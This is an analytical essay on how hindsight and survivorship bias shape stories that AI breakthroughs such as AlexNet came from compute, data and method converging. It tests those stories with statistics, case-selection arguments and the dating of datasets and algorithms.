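# Hindsight and survivorship bias in stories of converging AI breakthroughs

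## What is the convergence story, and what is the objection to it?

A convergence story explains a breakthrough by several inputs becoming available at the same time. In the history of artificial intelligence (AI), the inputs are computing power, data and method, and the standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition program that three researchers at the University of Toronto built in 2012. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet photo-labeling contest by a wide margin, and many accounts date the present era of AI from that win. Writers have explained later successes the same way, and some forecasters use the pattern to predict what comes next. The objection is that much of the pattern may result from how these histories are written, since their writers start from a known success and look back for whatever led to it.

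### The AlexNet story

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, made the best-known statement of the idea at the Computer History Museum in California in September 2024. She said that with AlexNet, three fundamental elements of modern AI "converged for the first time": neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and computing on graphics chips. Timothy B. Lee reported the remark in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024). Hansen Hsu, a curator at the museum, gives the same account in nearly the same words in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025) and adds that each element needed the others. Li's claim about when the elements first came together could be true without Hsu's causal claim that they depended on each other, and vice versa.

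A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, computes a weighted average of them and passes a result on. Lee's example is a network that reads handwritten digits, taking in the brightness of each pixel and producing a probability for each of the ten digits. The weights start at random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a program gives the network an example with a known answer, works out which weights pushed the output toward that answer and which pushed it away, and adjusts every weight slightly in the helpful direction. It repeats this with new examples thousands or billions of times. Backpropagation, the usual technique for working out the adjustments, starts at the last layer and moves backward. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986, though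 others had found the basic idea before them.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, or the hardware that supplies it. Each adjustment to a weight takes arithmetic, so compute limits how large a network can be and how many examples it can train on. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularized deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Data are the examples a network trains on, and a large network with too few of them tends to memorize them and fail on new ones.

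Method covers the algorithm, the network design and the training technique. A better method gets more out of the same hardware and data. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by between 3 and 60 times a year, a range too wide to give a precise measure of method's contribution. The inputs also depend on one another, so describing them as three separate streams that happen to meet is a simplification. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms, so progress in method requires compute.

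Lee's article tells the story through three visionaries who pursued unfashionable ideas despite widespread doubt. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, through two periods in which most researchers lost interest in them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, suspected that graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw video-game scenes by doing many small calculations at once, would also be useful for science. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for programming GPUs to do work other than graphics. Wall Street disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent, though shares in general also fell sharply that year.

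Li began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. A mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far." She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. The finished collection held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. In 2009 the main computer vision conference accepted the paper as a poster rather than a lecture.

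Neither Huang nor Li had neural networks in mind. Hinton's group brought the bets together when his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a network on ImageNet with two Nvidia cards. Much of the story's appeal comes from three unrelated bets paying off in one result. That is also a reason to be suspicious of it, because anyone telling the story after 2012 knows which bets to include.

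### Overhang, and why forecasters care

An overhang is a stock of one input, such as hardware, that has built up unused because another input is missing. Most writers use the word for hardware, but they disagree on the details. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies it when enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The entry on computing overhang at LessWrong, a discussion forum, applies it when new algorithms can use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, lists the term's different meanings and recommends that people either define it whenever they use it or stop using it.

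Steve Newman describes two overhangs in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The World Wide Web spread fast in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems. Factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern argues that such hardware would sit idle because of a circular problem. Good results would have justified spending on large neural networks, but finding the techniques behind good results took many failed and expensive trials. Researchers got out of the circle only when hardware became so cheap that they could fail repeatedly on almost no budget.

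Forecasters care because gains in different inputs multiply. The LessWrong entry includes an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. That is a little more than threefold a year, which is very fast, but a forecaster watching the trend would have seen it coming. If nobody had run the problem on newer machines until a good algorithm turned up in 2003, the whole gain would have appeared at once.

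So a jump requires stocks that build up unused and then come into use together, and multiplication alone does not produce one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same kind of multiplication to the future. If AI systems begin to improve AI software, effective training compute, meaning raw compute adjusted for better algorithms, could rise a trillion-fold in a decade. Multiplying this by the growth in compute available for running the systems gives a total increase of about 10<sup>16</sup>, or roughly 40 times a year. That projection concerns fast growth rather than idle stocks, but it shows how quickly a few separate factors multiply into a very large number.

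A forecaster can only use history to judge whether stocks ever come into use together, which is why AlexNet is used as evidence. One objection to the argument for jumps is that a slightly worse method should be able to use the same idle hardware slightly earlier, so progress would be gradual. Whether this usually happens is an empirical question, and the famous cases are a reliable guide only if they are a fair sample.

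The question has also affected arguments about how fast to develop AI. Some people who worried about the dangers of AI used to argue for developing it as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's hardware and no single advance could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls this approach suicidal, arguing that researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems with human interests.

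### Hindsight bias and survivorship bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning it than before. In *Hindsight Bias*, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs (2012) give the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chances of winning the presidency at about 60 percent. After Obama wins in November, the voter decides that the chances in August were at least 80 percent. Experimenters measure the effect by collecting estimates before and after an event, or by telling one group the outcome and asking them to estimate as if they did not know it.

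Roese and Vohs distinguish misremembering one's own forecast from believing that the event had to happen, and the second bears on histories of technology. This belief grows out of explanation, because a sequence with a beginning, a middle and an end makes events seem to follow from one another. As Roese and Vohs summarize the research, "the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias." A surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias if people find a coherent explanation that removes the surprise. This may apply to AlexNet, which surprised most of the field and has a very coherent explanation in the meeting of three inputs.

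Hsu writes that by 2012 "the time was ripe" for AlexNet. But Li's memoir, which Lee quotes, records that after two contests with barely any improvement she had begun to wonder whether ImageNet was a bet her team had lost. Her uncertainty is better evidence of how things looked in 2011. Knowledge from hindsight is still useful for present and future decisions, as Roese and Vohs point out, but it misleads when people use it to judge what others should have known. It was sensible to buy GPUs in 2013 because of AlexNet, but it is hindsight bias to conclude that the conference organizers of 2009 should have known what ImageNet would lead to.

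Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes while the failures are out of view. The usual example is the bombers of the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University, wrote memoranda on aircraft damage during the war that were published decades later as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In one of his hypothetical examples, 400 bombers set out and 359 return, with 202 hits among them. The engines make up 27 percent of the planes' surface but have only 19 percent of the hits. If enemy fire lands evenly, the missing engine hits must be on planes that did not return.

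Wald used the counts of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on to calculate that a plane survives a single hit 85 percent of the time on average. To get the chance of surviving a hit to a particular part, he multiplied that figure by the part's share of the hits seen and divided by its share of the surface. For the engines the result is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61, so one engine hit brings the plane down 39 percent of the time. One fuselage hit brings it down only 5 percent of the time, although the returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines.

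The popular version, in which Wald stops the generals from putting armor in the wrong place, has less evidence behind it. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armor in the memoranda. A later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis does confirm that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman attributes the rest of the story to a temptation to write history as it should have been, so people have embellished the standard example of survivorship bias in retelling it.

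### Three charges against the evidence

Writers of these stories start with a celebrated result and ask what made it possible. They find compute, data and a method, because any working AI system has all three. A reader commenting on Lee's article cites the economist Brian Arthur, who holds that every new technology is a new combination of existing ones. If Arthur is right, a writer can describe any success as a convergence, so the fact that AlexNet fits the description is not evidence of anything special. It is still easy to generalize from one case. The software company WorkOS retold Li's account on its blog under the heading "Breakthroughs are usually convergences."

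They also leave out failed combinations, cases in which people at the time believed the hardware, the data or knowledge, and the method were ready, but the result fell well short of what they had promised. This is a separate fault, because even a complete list of AI successes, including those that came from one input alone, would not show how often a promising combination fails. Wald could correct for the lost bombers because he knew how many had taken off, but nobody keeps a comparable record of research programs. Roese and Vohs describe a habit that makes this gap easy to overlook. People accept that the future could go many ways, but when they look at the past they focus on the one outcome that occurred and neglect the part that chance played.

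The remaining objection is that the stories compress gradual work into one moment. By Hsu's own chronology, researchers built simple neural networks in the late 1950s, backpropagation reached a wide audience in 1986, and Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for a smaller set of images before he spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network that became AlexNet. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts that the credit belongs to a few people. He thinks Yann LeCun would have found AlexNet's design and training algorithm extremely recognizable in 1989, and he gives most of the credit for the leap to thousands of engineers. He can think of no single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, only steady support for the organizations that improve the shared hardware and software.

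Hindsight can hide a sudden advance as well as invent one, so restoring the steps that a compressed story leaves out can go too far. A historian who knows how AlexNet turned out can always find another precursor, and with enough of them any advance will look gradual, even one that people at the time rightly experienced as sudden.

All three charges are about whether a handful of successes supports the rule that progress jumps when compute, data and method come together. The successes are not in dispute. AlexNet did win, and by Hsu's account almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before it and almost all of them did afterward. The rule could still be correct, but showing that would take cases chosen without regard to how they turned out.

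## How can selection alone make ordinary progress look like a convergence?

Political scientists also tend to start from a striking outcome, such as a revolution, and look back for its causes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the arguments of several influential studies of this kind on wider sets of cases. One argument concerned the developing countries that grew fastest between 1960 and the early 1980s. Governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all kept tight control over workers, and many scholars concluded that weak unions help an economy grow. Among East Asian countries, differences in labor repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. When Geddes scored developing countries around the world on the same scale, the figure fell to 7 percent. Labor repression was just as common in slow-growing countries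 as in fast-growing ones.

The scholars were right about the five countries, but they treated a trait that the successes shared as a cause of success without checking whether the failures had it too. It is easy to make the same mistake with convergence stories. Selection can make a field's ordinary, uneven progress look like a convergence in at least four ways.

### Every success has the necessary inputs

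Suppose a learning system needs some minimum of compute, data and method, so every success has all three. Suppose also that teams had all three on 40 occasions over several decades, and that 4 of these led to a celebrated breakthrough. A historian who studies the 4 breakthroughs finds all three inputs every time, but a forecaster who predicted a breakthrough on each of the 40 occasions would have been right only 10 percent of the time. If there had been 400 such occasions and still only 4 breakthroughs, the forecaster would have been right 1 percent of the time, while the historian would still find all three inputs in every breakthrough. Even careful study of the 4 breakthroughs would not show the historian whether there had been 40 occasions or 400.

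Geddes found a real case with similar proportions. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly to military threats from abroad, acting on societies where the upper class had its own economic base and peasant villages ran their own affairs. Geddes identified nine Latin American countries with roughly that structure and found eight instances in which one of them lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. A revolution followed within 20 years only once, in Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without such a defeat. Geddes does not call this a refutation, because she did not pick the countries at random and her measure of threat was crude. But anyone who had used Skocpol's three cases to predict revolutions from defeats would have done badly.

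Studying successes can still help us work out how something came about and suggest causes, as Geddes allows. A single success without one of the inputs would also show that the input is not necessary. If teams without all three inputs never succeed, having them raises the chance of success from 0 to 10 percent, and a funder might reasonably accept those odds. The 10 percent rate is evidence only against the stronger claim that progress jumps whenever the inputs meet.

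The real percentage depends on the unrecorded failures. Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, calls the equivalent problem in business the undersampling of failure. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), he argues that companies with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce. Managers who copy the people at the top may then take the same risks as people who never got promoted.

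This shortage also makes bold projects look better than they are. Suppose 100 teams each make a small, safe improvement, while 100 others each gamble on combining new hardware, a new dataset and an untried method. If 5 of the gambles succeed spectacularly and the other 95 produce nothing, every result famous enough for a history book comes from a gamble. Even if the small improvements added up to just as much progress, the history would make it look as if progress comes from combining everything at once.

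### Unrelated arrivals cluster by chance

Inputs that have nothing to do with one another will sometimes become available at about the same time. Suppose that n inputs arrive independently, each equally likely to arrive at any moment in a period of T years. Let w be the number of years within which arrivals count as "together", and let r be w divided by T. The chance that all n arrive within w years of one another is

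n·r<sup>n−1</sup> − (n−1)·r<sup>n</sup>

All n inputs arrive within w years of each other in one of two ways. In the first, one input arrives at least w years before the period ends, and the rest follow within w years. A given input has a chance of 1 − r of arriving that early, and each of the others then has a chance r of landing in the w years after it. Any of the n inputs could come first, so the chance of this case is n·r<sup>n−1</sup>·(1 − r). In the second, all the inputs land in the last w years, which has a chance of r<sup>n</sup>. Adding the two chances gives the formula, which Yuan (2026), in *Exact Closed-Form Formulae for Linear and Circular Continuous Scan Statistics*, traces to a 1928 book by the mathematician William Burnside.

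With three inputs, a period of 30 years and a window of 5, r is 1/6 and the chance is 3/36 − 2/216, or about 7 percent. That is small for any one problem, but AI researchers have worked on many, including speech, translation, chess, driving and protein shapes, and each needs its own compute, data and method. Among 50 independent trios, chance alone would produce three or four apparent convergences. If writers tell only those three or four stories, readers will see a pattern.

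The odds rise quickly when the writer can choose the window and the inputs. Widening the window from five years to ten raises the chance for one trio to 26 percent. The choice of inputs matters more. A writer might consider graphics chips, the software for programming them, a labeled dataset, a network design and a training technique, and then build the story around whichever three arrived closest together. Yuan derives an exact formula for the chance that at least three of any number of random points fall within a given window. For five candidate inputs over 30 years and a five-year window, it gives 46 percent.

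AlexNet fails even the simple version of the test if its method dates from 1986, the year of backpropagation. CUDA dates from 2006 and ImageNet from 2009, so the three dates span 23 years and only the last two are close. If three dates are picked at random from a 30-year period, there is a 49 percent chance that at least two fall within three years of each other, so the closeness of CUDA and ImageNet is very weak evidence of convergence.

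Real inputs are not independent. Cheaper hardware encourages people to collect larger datasets, and good results on those datasets encourage chip makers to serve researchers. Arrivals should therefore cluster more than the formula predicts, and a true convergence story would explain why. The formula gives the number of coincidences to expect if the inputs were independent. To show that there are more, someone would have to count the trios that never clustered.

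### The last arrival and the meaning of "enough"

If a result needs three inputs, it cannot be achieved until the last one arrives. When success follows soon afterward, the last input looks like the trigger. If n inputs arrive at random times over T years, the average gap between neighboring dates is T/(n+1), or 7.5 years for three inputs over 30 years. On average, the last input arrives 7.5 years after the second and 15 years after the first. A historian looking back sees two inputs that were available for years before a third seemed to trigger the result. This looks just like an overhang, but differences in the three arrival dates are enough to produce it.

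In such a case, the last input to arrive was the binding one, since nothing else was missing, but its coming last may have been chance. If the order is random, each of the three inputs has a one-in-three chance of arriving last, and a writer who concludes from one breakthrough that data are generally the scarce input is generalizing from a single random outcome.

All of these dates assume that someone can tell when enough of an input became available. Nobody knew in 2008 how much calculation good image recognition would take. After 2012, two Nvidia cards appeared to be enough, because the winner had used two. If "enough" means whatever the winner used, the date when enough was available will tend to fall shortly before the win.

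The date when researchers had enough compute for a breakthrough depends on which method they are assumed to use. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimated from a hundred computer vision models that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months on ImageNet. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score falls 16-fold in three years. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, that saving is worth eight years of hardware progress. Researchers using the methods of 2015 would therefore have had enough compute to match AlexNet's score around 2004, five years before ImageNet appeared, whereas with AlexNet's own method they had enough around 2012, which fits the convergence story.

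Scholarly accounts have this difficulty too. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024) argue that labeled datasets let researchers realize the potential of neural networks, whose theory dates from the second half of the twentieth century, once computing power was no longer a major problem. That may well be right, but the easiest way to date that change is by the successes themselves. The three also argue that researchers developed particular models to solve particular datasets, and that the models would not exist without those datasets. If so, the arrival of methods cannot be dated separately from that of data, because researchers developed some methods in response to data.

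The year a history ends can also bias it. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation had dropped from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 and then 10 percent, and Hirschman suggested that the competing groups in society were learning to restrain themselves. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of learning. Hirschman's history ended at a low because the low made the subject interesting, and histories of AI usually end at a triumph for the same reason.

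### Six advances and the age of their ingredients

In 2016 the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross offered what looks like numerical evidence that data are the input that limits AI progress. His Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* reviews the "most publicized AI advances" of the previous thirty years and gives the age of each one's main algorithm and dataset at the time.

| Year | Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
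|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | 10 | 3 |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats chess champion Garry Kasparov | 14 | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 17 | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 20 | 1 |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet nears human performance at labeling objects | 25 | 4 |
| 2015 | Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 23 | 2 |
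| | Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages match the essay's, about eighteen years and less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that key algorithms often sit unused in the literature until someone builds a large, high-quality dataset, and that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

The way he chose the advances and dated the ingredients could explain much of the pattern in the table. Chance alone does not explain it. If the dataset and the algorithm were equally likely to be the newer ingredient, the dataset would be newer in all six cases only once in 64 tries.

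Choosing breakthroughs by their publicity gives a biased sample, because the press covers contests and claims of human-level performance, and both need a way to measure performance. The measure is often a recent dataset, which soon becomes too easy to show further progress. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, followed 1,079 curves of the best results on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests built on datasets. In 378 of them, the results came close to their ceiling very early and then hardly improved. A program can only catch up with people on a dataset while there is still a gap to close, so such news tends to come when the dataset is young, whereas the algorithm can be any age.

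Wissner-Gross also dates the two columns differently. He counts algorithms from their original proposal, even though by his own description five of the six systems used a variant. Google's engineers designed GoogLeNet in 2014, but he dates its algorithm from the convolutional networks of 1989. DeepMind published its deep version of Q-learning in 2013, but he dates the algorithm from 1992. For datasets, he tends to count from the latest version. Watson drew on Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which opened in 1971, among other sources, but he dates them from an update one year before the contest. He dates the web pages used by Google's translation system from their collection in the year of its breakthrough, although the web had been public since 1991.

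Using one rule for both columns narrows the gap. If both use first versions, Watson's data dates from Wikipedia's opening and the translation data from the start of the public web. The average dataset is then 6.5 years old, and the gap shrinks from 15.5 years to 11.7. If both use the newest versions, GoogLeNet's algorithm is new and the Atari algorithm is two years old, so the average algorithm is 10.5 years old and the gap is 7.8 years. This second calculation still uses the old algorithm dates for the other four systems. If their variants were also a year or two old, hardly any gap would remain.

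The table has no column for hardware. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had built to search chess positions, and these had at least as much to do with beating Kasparov as a collection of grandmaster games. Nobody assembles 1.8 trillion words of text, as Google did for its translation system, before machines can process them. A dataset may therefore be recent because hardware only recently became good enough to use it, in which case compute was the limiting input and the dataset's date merely reflects that. The Atari "dataset" is an odder choice because it is software that runs old video games, and the learning program made its own training examples by playing them.

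Wissner-Gross could fairly reply that a gap remains when first versions are counted consistently, and that he only offered a hypothesis, hedged with "perhaps" and "if correct". He also forecast that existing algorithms and hardware, if trained on the right data, might soon write long creative works, pass standardized examinations and pass the Turing test. Language models did pass demanding examinations within about seven years, but they used a network design from 2017 and far more compute than anyone had used in 2016. The forecast was good about the results, but its premise that existing algorithms and hardware might need only the right data is doubtful.

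A simple way to test his table is to draw a random sample of forgotten papers from the same years and date their algorithms and datasets by the same rules. If the typical paper also applied a variant of an 18-year-old algorithm to a 3-year-old dataset, the table would describe how researchers work in general, and nothing specific to breakthroughs.

### Four breakthroughs and four sources of data

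Jack Morris, an AI researcher, made a related argument in 2025 in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four breakthroughs. Deep neural networks took off with AlexNet in 2012. Google published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, followed in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. Morris says the underlying mechanisms all arguably existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough was the first use of a new data source at scale. The sources were, in order, ImageNet, the text of the web, human judgments, and "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

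The claim depends on what "at scale" means. Google's translation system learned from 1.8 trillion words and word fragments of web and news text in 2005, twelve years before the transformer. Li's team bought human judgments in bulk on Mechanical Turk to label ImageNet more than a decade before 2022. DeepMind's Atari program learned from game scores, which a computer calculates, nine years before the first reasoning model. Morris might answer that the translation system learned a much narrower skill from the text, and that Atari scores are no substitute for checked proofs or code. But if a use counts as "at scale" only when it led to the breakthrough, every breakthrough is the first use at scale by definition.

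Even a strict definition would reduce the problem without removing it. A learning system that can do something new has usually trained on data that taught it to, so almost any breakthrough will involve a new source of data. The pattern would mean more only if there were few cases in which researchers opened up a large new source and made little progress.

Morris also considers what would have happened without each method. He suggests that if nobody had invented AlexNet, another design might have come along that could handle ImageNet, and that older or different networks might have taken the transformer's place. As evidence, he cites a research team that spent about a year adapting a state-space model, a different type of network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. This is better evidence than a list of examples because it holds the data fixed and changes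 the method. But it shows only that a second method can work when a team already knows what score is possible and has modern hardware and a year to spend, not that researchers in 2017 had a substitute ready or how the result would have changed with different data.

The essay's forecast also undercuts its thesis. Morris names video as a likely source of the next breakthrough, since people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. He expects Google to train on it once models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough. If he is right, the breakthrough is limited by methods or compute, since the data have been available for years.

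The AI researcher Beren gives Morris some support. Beren's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* uses Qwen3 as its main example. This language model has nearly the same network design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Beren credits most of the difference to larger datasets and, above all, to data chosen to match the tasks used to test the models. If so, part of what forecasters count as better algorithms is better data. A reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had traced a factor of 6,930, out of an estimated total gain of 22,000, to specific algorithmic advances, which leaves only a factor of about 3 for everything else. One of that paper's coauthors replied that this remainder should not be read as the contribution of data. The paper measures progress using a model's error in predicting text, and nobody understands well how that error relates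 to performance on useful tasks.

Beren proposes an experiment that could settle whether language models improved through a convergence. Researchers would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute every time, and compare the four results. Beren expects the data to account for most of the gain. If the gain appeared only when the new design was trained on the new data, that would be direct evidence for a convergence, and it would not depend on anyone's choice of famous cases.

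### Datasets that led to nothing

Neither Wissner-Gross nor Morris counts the datasets that nobody used for anything remarkable. Ott and colleagues come closest to doing so. They collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language from Papers With Code, the largest public repository of such results. Only 1,935 (51 percent) had results from three or more different dates. The repository shows little or no further interest in the other 1,830 after their first result or two. Only 654 benchmarks had enough successive records to make the shape of their progress worth analyzing.

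Dataset use was also very uneven. The top 5 percent of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95 percent combined, and the top 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many as the other 90 percent. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Someone who looks at AI through its famous datasets therefore sees only the small fraction that were used most.

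These figures do not establish a failure rate of 49 percent. Some of the benchmarks were new when the study ended, and the repository is incomplete. Many were probably minor variations on older tests that nobody expected to change the field. A benchmark with few results may also have lacked a suitable method or enough compute, in which case it is not a failed combination. The count does show that new datasets are common and breakthroughs are rare, so a recent dataset behind every breakthrough is weak evidence that datasets cause them.

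Quality does not guarantee use either. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research on education data, found 172 different datasets in 204 papers. Two datasets that won a prize in the field had each been used six times, but another winner had been used only once.

A proper test would start with all the large datasets released in some year, whatever became of them. For each one, judges who did not know the outcome would record whether suitable hardware and methods existed at the time. Someone would then count how many led to a sharp advance within, say, three years, and compare that rate with the rate for similar problems that had received no new dataset. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic computing (hardware and sensors modeled on the brain), notes that there are few direct ways to measure whether anyone uses a dataset, so it relies on citations instead.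 Citations miss the cases that matter most here, in which people tried a dataset, got nowhere and never published.

### Landmarks as a clock

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander used a list of breakthroughs to forecast the next one. He was answering people who think artificial general intelligence must be far away because language models cannot lead to it and a new paradigm is needed. The breakthroughs on his list are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

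Alexander bases the forecast on Lindy's Law, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so Alexander expects about nine more before an advance of the same size, with a 25 percent chance of one within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the expected wait is about sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance of one within five.

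Alexander's arithmetic is correct if nine years is the median wait. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) models lifetimes with a Pareto distribution, in which something that has reached age k survives past age t with probability (k/t)<sup>c</sup>, for some constant c. If c is 1, the chance of surviving to twice the present age is one half, and the chance of ending within a third of the present age is one quarter. A third of nine is three and a third of sixteen is a little over five, matching Alexander's figures. The average wait is infinite when c is 1. If nine years were the average wait, c would be 2, and the 25 percent point would come after 1.4 years.

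The choice of landmarks affects the answer more than the choice of c. The method uses the list only to find the number of years since the last landmark of the right size. Someone who ranked the chatbots of 2022 alongside the transformer would get a 25 percent chance within 16 months, and counting the reasoning models of 2024 would shorten that to eight months. The essay gives no rule for deciding which advances are equal in size, and anyone ranking them in 2026 has the benefit of knowing what each one led to.

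The list may also be missing recent entries because it depends on hindsight. The public recognized the transformer's importance only with ChatGPT, five years after Google published the design. If recognition usually takes that long, the list might still lack a paradigm invented in 2023, and the wait since the last one would look longer than it is. The next paradigm would then be closer than Alexander estimates, which would strengthen his case against people who put it in the distant future.

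He compares his list to an evolutionary tree, and it includes only the ancestors of today's language models. It omits programs that once looked just as promising but left no descendants. Willison, in *A Grand Unified Theory of the AI Hype Cycle*, summarizes an account by the programmer Glyph in which the same cycle has repeated since the 1960s. Researchers discover and name a new mechanism, enthusiasts promote it as the path to true AI, and it turns out to be merely useful.

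Leaving out the failed candidates does little harm to the timing forecast, which depends on how many paradigms succeed per decade. It matters more for another of Alexander's arguments, that if language models stop improving, the leading companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have until one works. That argument depends on how often promising candidates succeed, which can't be estimated from a list of winners.

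A simpler calculation gives similar numbers. The five landmarks from 1967 to 2024 are 14 years apart on average. If such advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of another is 19 percent within three years and 30 percent within five. Adding the popularization of backpropagation in 1986, which is not on the list, raises these chances to about 23 and 36 percent. So the conclusion that a new paradigm could come soon is fairly robust, although this calculation mixes advances of very different sizes.

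Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that Lindy's law can work even if the underlying rate is constant, because someone who does not know the rate should take a long wait as a sign that it is low. The effect holds for some kinds of things and not others. Ord concludes that the law's estimate is a good starting point for someone who knows little besides the current age, but that other methods may do better as more information comes in. Alexander also considers the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and the fact that AI systems are beginning to help with the research, and he treats the law as an upper bound on the wait.

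Lists that people made at the time would be a better way to measure the pace of progress. Surveys, conference programs and grant proposals from each year since 1990 record what researchers then considered a new paradigm. Tracking every entry would show how many became landmarks and how long it took anyone to notice, neither of which a list written in 2026 can show.

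## Was AlexNet the first time the three ingredients met?

Li said that neural networks, big data and graphics chips came together for the first time in AlexNet. Her claim holds if "big data" means ImageNet specifically. But researchers had trained the same kind of network on GPUs since 2006, and by February 2012, about seven months before AlexNet's win, a Swiss group had trained one on almost a million labeled images of Chinese characters. AlexNet was new in using a large collection of ordinary photographs, on a test that computer vision researchers took seriously.

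### The 2012 result

The ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The organizers scored teams by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Each photograph has one official label but may show several things, and with five guesses a program can name some of the others without losing points. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error at about 5 percent.

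The winning error was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, according to the organizers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In 2012 AlexNet, which the Toronto team entered as SuperVision, had an error of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent.

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 16.4 percent instead of 15.3. The official ImageNet results page lists both figures, 15.3 for an entry with extra training data and 16.4 for one that used only the pictures supplied for the contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) explain in the reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that the 16.4 entry averaged the predictions of five networks. The 15.3 entry added two more that had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million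 pictures. A single network got 18.2 percent. The 16.4 figure is fairer to compare with other entries.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a design that goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979 and that LeCun's team trained with backpropagation in 1989. In an ordinary network, each neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for every number in the picture. For AlexNet's pictures, which were 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, that would be 150,528 weights per neuron. A neuron in AlexNet's first layer connects only to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, so it needs only 363 weights. The network applies the same 363 weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. A filter may respond to an edge at a certain angle wherever the edge is. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Between some layers, a step called pooling keeps only the strongest response in each neighborhood.

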